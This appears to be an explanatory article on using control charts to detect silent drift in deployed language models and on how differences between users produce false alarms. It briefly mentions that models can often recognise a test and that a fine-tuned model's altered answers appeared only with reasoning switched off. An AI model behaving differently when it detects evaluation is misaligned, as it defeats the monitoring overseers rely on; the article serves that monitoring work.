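# Control charts for detecting drift in deployed AI models, and how differences between users affect false alarms

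## Silent drift and how a control chart works

A control chart is a rule for telling a real change in a repeated measurement from its ordinary variation. Walter Shewhart introduced it for industry in 1931. For example, an inspector weighs a few items from a production line every hour, plots their average, and looks for a fault whenever a point falls outside two limits set using measurements from a period when the line ran well. Hospitals and many other industries have since adopted the method.

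Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pose a similar problem. Companies run these models on their own servers and adjust them while people are using them, so a law firm that tested a model in January may be using a rather different one under the same name in March. Silent drift is a change in a deployed model's behaviour that nobody tells its users about. To watch for it with a control chart, someone measures an aspect of the model's behaviour every day and investigates when the measurement leaves its usual range. The arithmetic is almost the same as in a factory, but a factory's measurements come from one production line, whereas a chatbot's may come from millions of people who want different things from it.

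### What can change behind an unchanged name

A customer sends a provider some text and the name of a model, and gets text back. The provider can change several things that shape the reply while keeping the model's name the same. It can further train the model, which changes the weights, the billions of numbers the model acquired in training. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions it puts ahead of the user's text. It can lower the numerical precision, the number of bits that store each weight, which makes the model cheaper to run but may worsen its answers. It can also change the routing, which sends each request to one of several models, or the reasoning effort, which is how much working a model writes out before it answers. Many providers also run classifiers, separate models that block certain requests or replies, and can change those too.

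Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, apply the term "silent update" to any such change that materially affects what users see and is not publicly disclosed. They also show that a model can change while its name stays the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten releases. DeepSeek recorded those releases in public notes, but customers who relied on the name alone would not have known about them. Precision is harder to track because not all hosts disclose it. Together AI, which hosts other firms' models, states the format in which it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, another host, does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights.

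Changing a model's settings can alter its behavior, as changing its weights can. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming tool Claude Code, and in April it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. The model names stayed the same. Anthropic explained the first change inside the product. According to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company at first found the resulting complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback.

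Customers often cannot verify which version of a model is running. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered version names, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering them is the one in the published safety evaluation. Such checks are technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, which lets customers tell whether anything has changed. Elsewhere, outsiders have to infer changes from the model's behaviour.

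Behaviour varies, though, even when nobody has touched the model. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, give this as one reason to go on measuring AI systems after release. They also list the detection of drift among the unsolved problems and call validated methods "nascent". (*Drift* is a slippery word here. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeats each prompt twenty or thirty times and uses the word for the ordinary variation between the answers. Silent drift is a change over and above that variation.)

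One strange reply is therefore weak evidence of drift. Silent drift changes a distribution, such as how often the model refuses, how long its answers are, or how a grader's ratings of them are spread. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, imagines a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Nobody can tell whether the model has changed without knowing how much two runs of the same model usually differ, and studies seldom report that. The closest published figure Kaplan found comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and also checked each version against itself. The two disagreement rates from that check were 2.8% and 7.0%.

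### From conversations to scores and alarms

A chart needs numbers, and a conversation is not a number. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, sets out the conversion. Write the t-th interaction as

Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ),

where Pₜ is the prompt with its context, Rₜ is the model's response, and Uₜ is any feedback that follows, whether from the user or from a software tool. A scoring function turns each interaction into a single number, the behaviour score. It might be 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not, or the length of the reply, or a rating from a second AI model acting as judge. The monitor then combines the scores so far into a running statistic Wₜ and raises an alarm the first time that statistic passes a threshold b:

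τ = min{t ≥ 1 : Wₜ > b}.

The alarm time is τ, and control charts differ in their choice of W. In the simplest case, the scores follow one distribution, F₀, until an unknown time κ, and another, F₁, after it. An alarm before κ is a false alarm. If the alarm comes after κ, the detection delay is the number of readings between the two. Raising b makes false alarms rarer but delays longer. Every chart has this trade-off, though some have shorter delays than others for the same rate of false alarms.

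Xie thinks the simplest version is too simple for language models. People write their next prompt in response to the last answer, so one score can depend on earlier scores. A monitor should then test whether the distribution of each score, given what came earlier, has stayed the same.

The choice of score also limits what a chart can find. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the example of a model that invents fewer facts but refuses more requests. A chart of invented facts would show an improvement, and a single overall quality rating might not change. One indicator that *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes, the distribution of output lengths, takes almost no compute and needs no judge, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are good.

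### What an alarm can mean

If the daily share of refusals jumps, the model may have changed, or its users may have. For example, a newspaper story about chatbots and medicine could lead more people to ask about drug doses, and an unchanged model would then refuse more often. *Evaluation Blindness* classifies a provider's silent update and a shift in users' inputs as separate kinds of failure, and adds a third in which prompts grow longer until the answers deteriorate. All three can look identical on a chart of daily refusals.

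A change of scorer can also move the chart. A judge that misses one refusal in ten records a rate of 5% when the true rate is about 5.6%. This error does no harm as long as the judge stays the same. Replacing the judge with one that misses none raises the recorded rate by more than half a percentage point, even though the model and users have not changed.

The operator can collect readings in two ways, which differ in how many of these explanations they rule out. The first uses a fixed probe set, where the operator sends the model the same test prompts at regular intervals and scores the answers. Users play no part, so a change in the users cannot cause an alarm. Kaplan's probes for a single trait, such as willingness to accept being stopped or modified, consist of 30 questions in six wordings each, or 180 prompts. Kaplan also runs a "null test", which compares two independent samples from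 the same model. The difference should be zero, so any difference it finds shows how much apparent drift is noise.

Even with a fixed probe set, scores can shift because the judge assigning them has changed. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge rates the model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. This depends on the judge staying the same. If the judge is a commercial model that its provider can update under the same name, it can drift silently too. Operators would do well to have such a judge re-rate a saved set of answers from time to time.

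The second design charts live traffic, the conversations real users have with the model. A list of test prompts can only reveal changes that affect those prompts, and Abraham and Bucknall point out that a provider might tune a model to a well-known test set while its behaviour drifted elsewhere. Models can also often recognise a test. Kaplan found no sign that this distorted his results but could not rule it out. He did find that the test settings matter a great deal. One model that he had fine-tuned on partly harmful advice gave answers that looked unchanged when it reasoned before replying, but visibly altered ones when he switched the reasoning off. Live traffic consists of the requests people actually make, under the settings they use. But an alarm could still have any of the three explanations, and only someone with access to the logs can chart live traffic. Outsiders are mostly confined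 to probes, and even those may break a contract, since six of Abraham and Bucknall's nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

### The Shewhart chart, with an example

Every chart starts from a baseline period, a stretch of data from which the operator estimates normal behaviour. On Shewhart's chart the control limits usually lie three standard deviations above and below the baseline mean:

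limits = μ ± 3σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of whatever the operator plots. If that is a daily average, σ is the standard deviation of daily averages, which vary far less than individual conversations do. A point outside the limits raises the alarm.

Take a model that refuses 5% of conversations, and an operator who scores 1,000 of them each day. If each conversation is an independent draw with the same 5% chance of refusal, the daily refusal rate has a standard deviation of

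σ = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069,

or 0.69 percentage points. Three of those on either side of 5% put the limits at about 2.9% and 7.1%. In practice the operator expects 50 refusals a day and investigates at 29 or fewer, or at 71 or more. Statisticians know this version for proportions as a p chart, and SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, builds its limits in the same way, as a multiple of the standard error around the average proportion.

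When readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27% fall more than three standard deviations from the mean. The expected number of readings before a false alarm, called the in-control average run length or ARL0, is therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370. With one reading a day, a false alarm occurs roughly once a year. Counts of refusals only approximately follow a normal distribution because they have a longer tail on the high side. The exact binomial calculation gives an ARL0 nearer 330 days, with about three-quarters of false alarms at the upper limit.

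The time to a first false alarm varies widely around its average of 370 days. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis (2010), in *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications*, calculate that the standard deviation of this run length is also about 370, and they stress that its distribution is highly skewed. For the refusal chart, half of all first false alarms come within 257 days, and one in twenty within the first 19. An operator therefore learns rather little about whether a new chart works from an alarm in its third week.

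If the model changes so that the refusal rate rises by one standard deviation, from 5% to 5.69%, there are about seven more refusals a day. The upper limit is then two standard deviations above the new mean instead of three, and each day's reading has only about a 2.3% chance of crossing it. The chart takes 44 days on average to signal the change, and in one case in twenty it takes more than four months. It detects larger changes much sooner. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis give an average of 6.3 readings for a shift of two standard deviations and 2.0 for a shift of three.

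These delays depend on how much the readings vary, and a fixed probe set can reduce that variation. Suppose that out of 1,000 test prompts the model always refuses 40, refuses another 20 half the time, and never refuses the rest. The average is again 50 refusals a day, but only the 20 prompts it sometimes refuses add any variation, so the standard deviation drops to √(20 × 0.25), about 2.2 refusals or 0.22 percentage points. The same rise to 5.69% is now a shift of about three standard deviations, which a Shewhart chart catches in about two days on average instead of 44. This assumes that the change affects the model's answers to these test prompts.

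### Charts with a memory

A Shewhart chart is slow to notice small changes because it judges each reading alone. Ten days in a row at 5.7% are strong evidence of a change, yet no single one of them comes near the limit. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds the evidence up. First convert each reading into standard deviations from the baseline mean, zₜ = (xₜ − μ)/σ. Then, starting from zero, compute

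Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and raise an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. A mirror-image sum watches for falls, and a two-sided chart runs both.

*Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course slides (Bourazas, 2026), explains why the formula subtracts k and resets negative totals to zero. A plain running total of deviations would wander further from zero over time even if nothing changed. Subtracting k from every reading pulls the total down, so only a sustained rise can overcome the pull. Resetting negative totals to zero discards old evidence that nothing was wrong, which would otherwise delay the alarm after a change.

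With k = 0.5, refusal rates of 5.9%, 5.5%, 4.8% and 5.0% on four successive days take the sum to 0.81, 1.03, 0.24 and back to zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, each day adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, so the sum reaches a threshold of h = 5 in about ten days. SAS tables list an average of 10.38 readings, with an ARL0 of 465. The CUSUM therefore detects this shift in about a quarter of the time the Shewhart chart takes, and gives fewer false alarms.

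The table below compares the two charts for the refusal example. The Shewhart figures come from Antzoulakos and Rakitzis, except for the half-standard-deviation row, which follows from the normal distribution. The CUSUM figures come from SAS.

| Change in the daily refusal rate | New rate | Shewhart chart: average days to alarm | Two-sided CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5): average days to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
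| None (ARL0) | 5.00% | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 5.34% | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 5.69% | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.38% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 7.07% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM's advantage shrinks as the change grows, and at three standard deviations the Shewhart chart detects the change sooner. This is partly because of how the CUSUM is tuned. Bourazas recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to catch, and cites a proof by Moustakides that a CUSUM with this k has the shortest average delay for that shift among all charts with the same ARL0. A one-sided Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, so by the same rule it has the shortest average delay for a shift of six standard deviations, which in the refusal example would take the rate above 9%.

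The threshold h governs false alarms, and its effect is lopsided. For a one-sided CUSUM, Bourazas gives an approximation due to Siegmund:

ARL0 ≈ [exp(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1] / (2k²).

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the formula gives 938, against 931 in the SAS table, and running both sides halves the figure. The exponential term matters most, because it makes ARL0 rise much faster than the detection delay as h increases. According to the SAS tables, raising h from 4 to 5 to 6 on the two-sided chart raises ARL0 from 168 to 465 to 1,277, while the delay for a shift of one standard deviation goes from 8.4 to 10.4 to 12.4 days. Each step adds two days of delay and nearly triples the average time between false alarms. An operator who finds a CUSUM too noisy can therefore raise h with little added delay, provided the noise is of the kind the formula assumes.

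The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, reaches a similar result by a different route. It plots

Eₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁, starting from E₀ = μ,

in which λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest reading, and older readings fade geometrically. Its limits are

μ ± Lσ√( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] ).

The bracketed term makes the limits narrow at first and wider as the average takes in more data. With λ = 0.2 and L = 3, they settle at exactly one daily standard deviation from the center line, so in the refusal example the operator would check whether the smoothed rate stays between 4.3% and 5.7%. A small λ gives more weight to past days, which helps the chart detect small changes. Setting λ = 1 produces the Shewhart chart. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* describes tables for choosing the weight and the limit width together to reach a desired ARL0.

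Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, count shifts of up to one standard error as small and shifts of more than three as large. They recommend CUSUM or EWMA charts for small and moderate shifts that persist, and Shewhart charts for large shifts and brief disturbances. In a deployed model, a new set of weights causes a lasting shift, while a faulty update that the provider reverses the next day causes a brief disturbance. Since an operator rarely knows which to expect, they favour running a Shewhart chart alongside one of the others. Running two charts produces more false alarms. For the two in the table, the combined rate is at most about one every 206 days, and somewhat lower in practice because both charts will sometimes signal at the same time.

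### Setting up a chart, and what the figures assume

Zwetsloot and colleagues think most of the work comes before anyone plots a point. They divide control charting into four phases. In Phase 0, the operator decides what to measure and checks that the measuring system is sound, which for language models means checking the judge. Phase I is the baseline period. Phase II is monitoring, which needs a plan written beforehand for what to do after an alarm. In Phase III, maintenance, the operator checks whether the baseline still describes normal behaviour. Zwetsloot and colleagues complain that research concentrates on Phase II, although most of what anyone learns about a process comes from Phase I.

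They also warn against copying an ARL0 of 370 out of habit, because the right figure depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed change. A provider that has to wake an engineer for every alarm may want years between false alarms, while a hospital using a model to draft discharge letters may accept one a month.

A related mistake is to treat every detectable change as important. If the operator in the example scored a million conversations a day instead of 1,000, the standard deviation would fall to 0.02 percentage points and the limits would narrow to 4.93% and 5.07%. The chart would signal changes that no user could notice. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend that the operator first decide which changes are important, then widen the limits or raise k to match. For providers with this much traffic, that decision may well matter more than which chart they choose.

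The run lengths in the table hold only under certain conditions. The first is that the readings are independent, which daily refusal rates may not be. A news story that brings in unusual questions on Monday is likely to bring in more on Tuesday. For a one-sided CUSUM designed for an ARL0 of 200, Bourazas finds that a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings cuts the ARL0 to 38. A correlation of −0.5 raises it to 743, which means fewer false alarms but also slower detection of real changes. The usual remedy is to fit a time-series model to the baseline data, predict each reading from earlier ones, and chart the prediction errors.

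The figures also assume that the baseline is known. The example uses 5%, but an operator would have only an estimate from a few weeks of data, and Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that a chart generally needs an impractically large baseline sample to come close to its textbook performance. A smaller limitation is that the CUSUM delays assume the change arrives while the sum is at zero. Zwetsloot and colleagues consider it more informative to measure delays for changes that arrive after the chart has been running for a while, although Bourazas regards the difference as usually negligible for an ordinary CUSUM.

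Finally, the source of the data has to stay the same. The standard deviation of 0.69 points came from treating all 1,000 conversations as draws from a single pool with the same refusal rate every day. A fixed probe set meets the stability condition because its prompts never change. In live traffic, the users differ from day to day, some have many conversations, and people who ask about tax returns get fewer refusals than people who ask about explosives. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise checking the baseline data for a second source of variance like this, because it can produce many misleading signals on a chart that doesn't account for it.

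## How differences between users change the false-alarm rate

The limits on the refusal chart don't account for differences between users, yet a crime novelist may get a refusal every week and an accountant perhaps once a year. Whether such differences cause false alarms depends on which users are active each day and how many conversations each has. The effect ranges from none to a false alarm every four days.

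### Variance between users and within them

Write the score of user j's i-th conversation as

xᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall mean, uⱼ is the distance between user j's long-run average and that mean, and eᵢⱼ is the distance between this one conversation and the user's own average. The variance of uⱼ across users is the between-user variance, B. The variance of eᵢⱼ is the within-user variance, W. The two add up to the total variance of a single conversation, and the intraclass correlation is the share that lies between users:

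r = B / (B + W).

At r = 0 all users have the same long-run average. At r = 1 each user gets the same score every time.

If each response is scored 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and 5% are refusals, the total variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 however much users differ. Their differences only affect how much of that variance is between users (B) and how much is within them. If r = 0.05, B is 0.0024, and users' long-run refusal rates have a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. If those rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions, nearly one user in five has a rate below 1% and about one in twenty has a rate above 15%. So r can be small even when users differ a great deal, because chance strongly affects whether any single response is a refusal.

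Now suppose a day's n conversations come from users who have m each. The average of one user's m conversations has variance B + W/m, since averaging smooths out the noise within a user but not the user's own tendency. There are n/m users, so the daily average has variance

(B + W/m) / (n/m) = [(B + W)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The first factor is the textbook variance for n independent conversations. The second is the design effect, which measures how much repeated conversations from the same people inflate that variance. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, traces the design effect to the survey statistician Kish.

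### Four kinds of traffic

A chatbot might get 1,000 new users a day, each day a fresh random sample of the same population, with one conversation per user. Then m = 1 and the design effect is 1. If 5% of conversations end in a refusal on average, each conversation has a 5% chance of refusal, independently of the others, so the limits of 2.9% and 7.1% are right. They would be right even if the model always refused one user in twenty and never refused the rest. For a score such as reply length, whose mean does not determine its variance, the operator has to estimate σ from conversations with different users, because repeated conversations with one tester would leave out B.

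If the 1,000 conversations instead come from 50 new users with 20 each, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so they carry about as much information as 513 conversations from separate people. The standard deviation of the daily rate grows by a factor of √1.95, from 0.69 to 0.96 points. If the operator leaves the limits unchanged, they are now 2.15 standard deviations from the mean instead of three, and ARL0 falls from about 370 days to about 32. Widening the limits to 2.1% and 7.9% would restore ARL0, but a rise in the refusal rate to 5.69% would then take 89 days to detect on average, compared with 44 when each conversation came from a different user.

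Some users have many more conversations than others, so putting the average number into the formula understates the design effect. If 500 users have one conversation each and five have 100 each, the average is about two, which gives a design effect of 1.05. The true figure is about 3.5, because half of all conversations come from the five heavy users. Public logs contain such users. WildChat is a collection of conversations between volunteers and OpenAI's models, with a scrambled ("hashed") internet address for each user. To remove addresses that several people probably shared, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, dropped those that spanned many countries or languages or had more than 161 conversations. This removed fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but about a fifth of the conversations.

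False alarms become less frequent if the same people return every day and each has the same number of conversations each day. Differences between users then affect the chart's average level but not its day-to-day variation, so only the within-user variance counts. The standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √0.95, which makes the usual limits slightly too wide and raises ARL0 to about 480 days. A fixed probe set has the same effect on a larger scale, with prompts in place of users. In the earlier example, 89% of the variance was between prompts, and repeating the same prompts removed it.

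The worst case is a change in the mix of users. Suppose the model refuses one group 14% of the time and everyone else 4% of the time. If that group makes up 10% of traffic, the average refusal rate is 5%. If it grows to 25% of traffic, the average rises to 0.25 × 14% + 0.75 × 4% = 6.5%, about 0.7 standard deviations below the upper limit. The daily rate then exceeds the limit on roughly one day in four for as long as the new mix lasts. A CUSUM would also signal within about four days. Neither chart can distinguish this change in users from a model that has started refusing the same requests more often.

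A changing mix of users can shift what a product is used for. Hicke and Tomlinson analysed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, together with daily samples of all its conversations, over six months of 2024. Simple fact lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users barely changed their habits, and the trends came from new users who used the product differently. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the change within a typical user's history.

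*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how people react to refusals in WildChat and a similar collection, reports a case that looks much like the fourth one. Among WildChat prompts with at least a slight moderation risk, a single dated version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. Kireyev's measures of prompt content and risk accounted for the drift, which suggests that the requests had changed and the model had not. An outsider cannot be sure of this, because there is no way to check from outside that the dated name led to the same system throughout.

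### What is known about r

The value r = 0.05 is an assumption. No published study appears to report an intraclass correlation by user for refusals, reply length or any other behaviour score of a deployed model. The 5% refusal rate has firmer support from Kireyev's samples of general WildChat traffic, in which three OpenAI models refused between 1.9% and 5.7% of the time.

One could estimate r from WildChat, which includes hashed IP addresses. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) already uses them to follow people over time. The other large public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, was released without user identifiers. Addresses only roughly identify people, since one person may use several and several people may share one, and both errors would tend to understate the design effect. WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson find that they resemble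 Copilot's most active users far more than its ordinary ones.

Kireyev does report how much clustering by user increases the standard error of a different estimate, the effect of a refusal on whether the user sends another message. It grows by a factor of about 1.2 for GPT-4o and 6.55 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second figure is surprisingly large, because that sample has 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users, or just under three each. If every user had three, the standard error of a plain average could grow by a factor of at most √3 (about 1.7), reached when r = 1. Much of the rest must come from a minority of very heavy users and from the unequal weights that Kireyev's method gives to conversations.

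Retrying probably adds to the correlation between refusals, beyond what stable differences between users produce. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, 78% of the messages people wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, and some users pasted the same prompt into one new conversation after another. One determined person can therefore produce a run of refusals on a refusal chart in a single day.

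When users supply the score themselves, r may be far higher. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), people rated messages written by a language model, and the intraclass correlations were between 0.54 and 0.82 for most of the ratings and 0.23 for perceived empathy. These figures mostly reflect the raters rather than the model. But with r = 0.6 and 20 ratings per person, a chart of user ratings has a design effect of 12.4.

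Researchers who evaluate models met the same statistics earlier, with questions in place of users. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that answers to related questions are not independent and proposed a clustered standard error. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets it out, the formula is

SE² = SE²₀ + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

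where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over every pair of different scores from the same cluster. An operator can apply this to a log with users as the clusters. It measures the extra variance directly, with no need to assume a value of r or equal numbers of conversations.

Clustering errors by user requires enough users. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, below which clustered errors tend to be too small. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examines 202 conversations from four people. Of 67 associations that looked significant in the pooled data, only 26 remained significant when the analysis resampled whole users, though the paper notes that this is a rough check with four users.

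### Why heavy traffic makes it worse

Collecting more conversations each day reduces the sampling noise in the daily average, but not the swings caused by changes in the mix of users, because a larger sample from Monday still reflects Monday's mix. The textbook limits narrow as the sample grows while these swings stay the same size, so false alarms become more frequent.

The table below assumes that the often-refused group's share varies independently each day around 10%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A change of that size moves the daily refusal rate by 0.2 points, too little to matter much at 1,000 conversations a day.

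| Conversations a day | Standard deviation from sampling alone (points) | Textbook limits | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.9% to 7.1% | 250 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 4.35% to 5.65% | 37 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 4.79% to 5.21% | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 4.93% to 5.07% | 1.3 |

At a million conversations a day, the chart is in alarm three days out of four. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds the same pattern where a model does the scoring. Ordinary standard errors ignore the variance that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of prompts, which made them 53% to 70% too small in two applications. In a third, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the data grew.

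### Limits from day-to-day variation

Quality engineers have known the problem for decades under the name of overdispersion. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, describes charts on which the limits hug the mean while the points are all over the place, and proposes to measure the variation between days where the textbook formula assumes it. The operator first converts each day's proportion pₜ into textbook standard deviations from the mean p̄:

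zₜ = (pₜ − p̄)/σₜ, with σₜ = √(p̄(1 − p̄)/nₜ).

If the binomial formula held, these values would have a standard deviation of 1. To find the one they actually have, average the absolute differences between successive days and divide by 1.128, which is the average difference between two independent readings whose standard deviation is 1. Call the result σ_z. The limits of Laney's p-prime chart are then

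p̄ ± 3σₜσ_z.

*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives twenty weeks of data on English emergency departments, which saw about 280,000 patients a week, on average 95.3% of them within four hours. Standard limits lie only 0.12 percentage points either side of that average, and sixteen of the twenty weeks fall outside them. Laney's limits are wider by a factor of σ_z, which is about 10.6 here, so they run from 94.0% to 96.6% and contain every week.

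The chart works well on some of the refusal cases. With 50 new users a day and 20 conversations each, σ_z is about 1.4, which gives the correct limits of 2.1% and 7.9% without the operator needing to know r. In the last row of the table, σ_z is about 9.2, so the limits widen to 4.4% and 5.6% and ARL0 returns to about 370 days. The chart would still catch a rise to 5.69% within two days on average, but it would take about 44 days to catch a rise to 5.2%. With this much variation in the mix, a chart based on a million conversations a day detects a change no better than one based on about 12,000 would if the mix were steady.

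Laney's chart does not prevent false alarms caused by a lasting shift in the mix of users. If the mix was steady throughout the baseline period, σ_z is close to 1 and the limits barely change, so the growth of the often-refused group from 10% to 25% still sets off an alarm every four days. If the mix fluctuates slowly, successive days resemble each other, so the differences between them understate the full variation and the limits are too narrow. When the correlation between successive daily rates is 0.5, the limits are at 2.1 standard deviations, and about one reading in 30 falls outside them.

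Uneven traffic also causes problems, because Laney's formula widens the limits on quiet days as though all the variation were sampling noise. Suppose daily traffic is a million on weekdays and a quarter of a million at weekends. The weekend limits would be twice as wide, even though nearly all the variation comes from the mix of users and is as large on a Saturday as on a Tuesday. Weekend changes would therefore be easy to miss.

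Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, describe a chart similar to Laney's that can be used for scores that are not proportions, such as reply length. It also uses the differences between successive readings, and its limits matched Laney's in their tests on proportions. They caution that it is unsuitable for strongly seasonal or strongly correlated data, and that limits based on fewer than about 20 to 25 readings are unreliable.

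### Reweighting to a fixed mix

A changing mix calls for a change in what the operator plots. Compute the refusal rate separately for each group of users, then average the groups with weights fixed at their shares in the baseline period:

x̃ₜ = Σ w_g x_gₜ,

where x_gₜ is the rate in group g on day t and w_g is the group's baseline share. After the often-refused group has grown to 25% of traffic, this gives 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%, and the false alarms stop. In this example the correction costs nothing in precision, because the standard deviation of the reweighted rate is 0.68 points before and after the shift. It does cost something when a group nearly disappears. If the group shrinks to 1% of traffic, ten conversations a day have to stand for a tenth of the total, and the standard deviation rises to 1.23 points. (Hospitals go further and compare each patient's outcome with what they expected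 for that patient, which is called risk adjustment.)

Reweighting corrects only for groups that the operator records. If the often-refused group consists of novelists and chemists, and chemists replace novelists, the group's refusal rate can change even though the model has not. Groups should also be based on something the model cannot influence, such as the topic of a conversation's first message. In seven of Kireyev's thirteen main comparisons, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. A model that starts refusing more therefore changes which later messages it receives, and if groups were based on those messages, reweighting would hide part of the model's change from the chart.

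*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance*, which covers disease rates in small areas, treats wider limits as a last resort, to use only after adjusting for whatever explains the excess variation. The same order makes sense for language models, because wider limits suppress real alarms as well as false ones, whereas reweighting removes a cause of false alarms and leaves the chart as sensitive as it was. An operator can reweight first and then apply Laney's method to the variation that remains.

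### Changes that reach few users

An average also hides severe changes that affect few users. Suppose an update raises the model's refusal rate from 5% to 50% in a language that accounts for 1% of traffic. The overall rate rises by 0.01 × 45 = 0.45 percentage points, to 5.45%. That increase is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. On average, a Shewhart chart takes more than three months to signal a change of that size, and a CUSUM chart takes about three weeks.

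A separate chart for that language performs far better, even though it covers only ten conversations a day. If it raises an alarm at four or more refusals out of ten, it gives a false alarm about once in 970 days and detects the change in 1.2 days on average. But nobody knows in advance which 1% of traffic an update will affect. An operator who splits all traffic into a hundred such groups and charts each one gets a false alarm about every ten days.

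### One chart per user

The traffic can be split until each user has a separate chart. This could suit a company that provides an assistant to regular customers and wants to know if it has changed for any of them. Suppose the score is reply length and each point is one user's average over the day's 20 conversations. Averaging divides the within-user variance by 20, so even with r = 0.05, the variance between users is about equal to the variance within them. The between-user part is 0.05 of the original variance, and the within-user part is 0.95/20, or 0.0475.

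The simplest design gives all users the same limits, set three standard deviations of the pooled readings above and below the overall mean. Because the pooled variance is twice the within-user variance, the limits lie 3 × √2 = 4.24 of a user's own standard deviations from the center. Averaged over all users, the false-alarm rate is the intended 1 in 370 readings. A typical user, whose average equals the overall mean, has a false alarm about once in 45,000 readings, or once in 123 years. A user whose average lies two between-user standard deviations above the mean is only 2.24 standard deviations from the upper limit and has a false alarm about once in 80 readings. Users at least that far from the mean, in either direction, make up less than 5% of the total but cause two-thirds of the false alarms.

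The common limits also work poorly for the typical user. If a change in the assistant shifts that user's readings by two of the user's own standard deviations, the common limits take 80 readings on average to detect it, while limits centered on the user's own average would take 6.3.

Individual limits, three within-user standard deviations around each user's own mean, give everyone the same rate of 1 in 370. They rely on people's habits staying put, and Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data suggest that they mostly do. They also need a baseline for every user, which newcomers lack. (Psychologists handle this with multilevel baselines, which borrow from everyone else's data.)

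### False alarms across thousands of charts

With 10,000 users, a rate of 1 in 370 produces 27 false alarms a day. Suppose that one day the assistant has changed for 20 users, each by four of that user's own standard deviations. The charts flag about 17 of them, together with the 27 false alarms, so roughly three in five alarms are false.

One answer is to control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of alarms that are false. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, set out the standard procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995:

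1. For each of the N users, compute a p-value, the probability that an unchanged user would produce a reading at least this extreme.
2. Put the p-values in order, from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a tolerated proportion q, and find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most (i/N) × q.
4. Raise alarms for the first i users and no others.

With 10,000 users and q = 10%, a user who stands out alone is flagged only if their p-value is 0.00001 or less, which corresponds to a reading about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean. If 20 users stand out together, the threshold for each is 0.0002, or about 3.7 standard deviations. On the day when 20 users have really changed, the procedure flags about 11 of them instead of 17, and raises about one false alarm instead of 27. When nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm about one day in ten.

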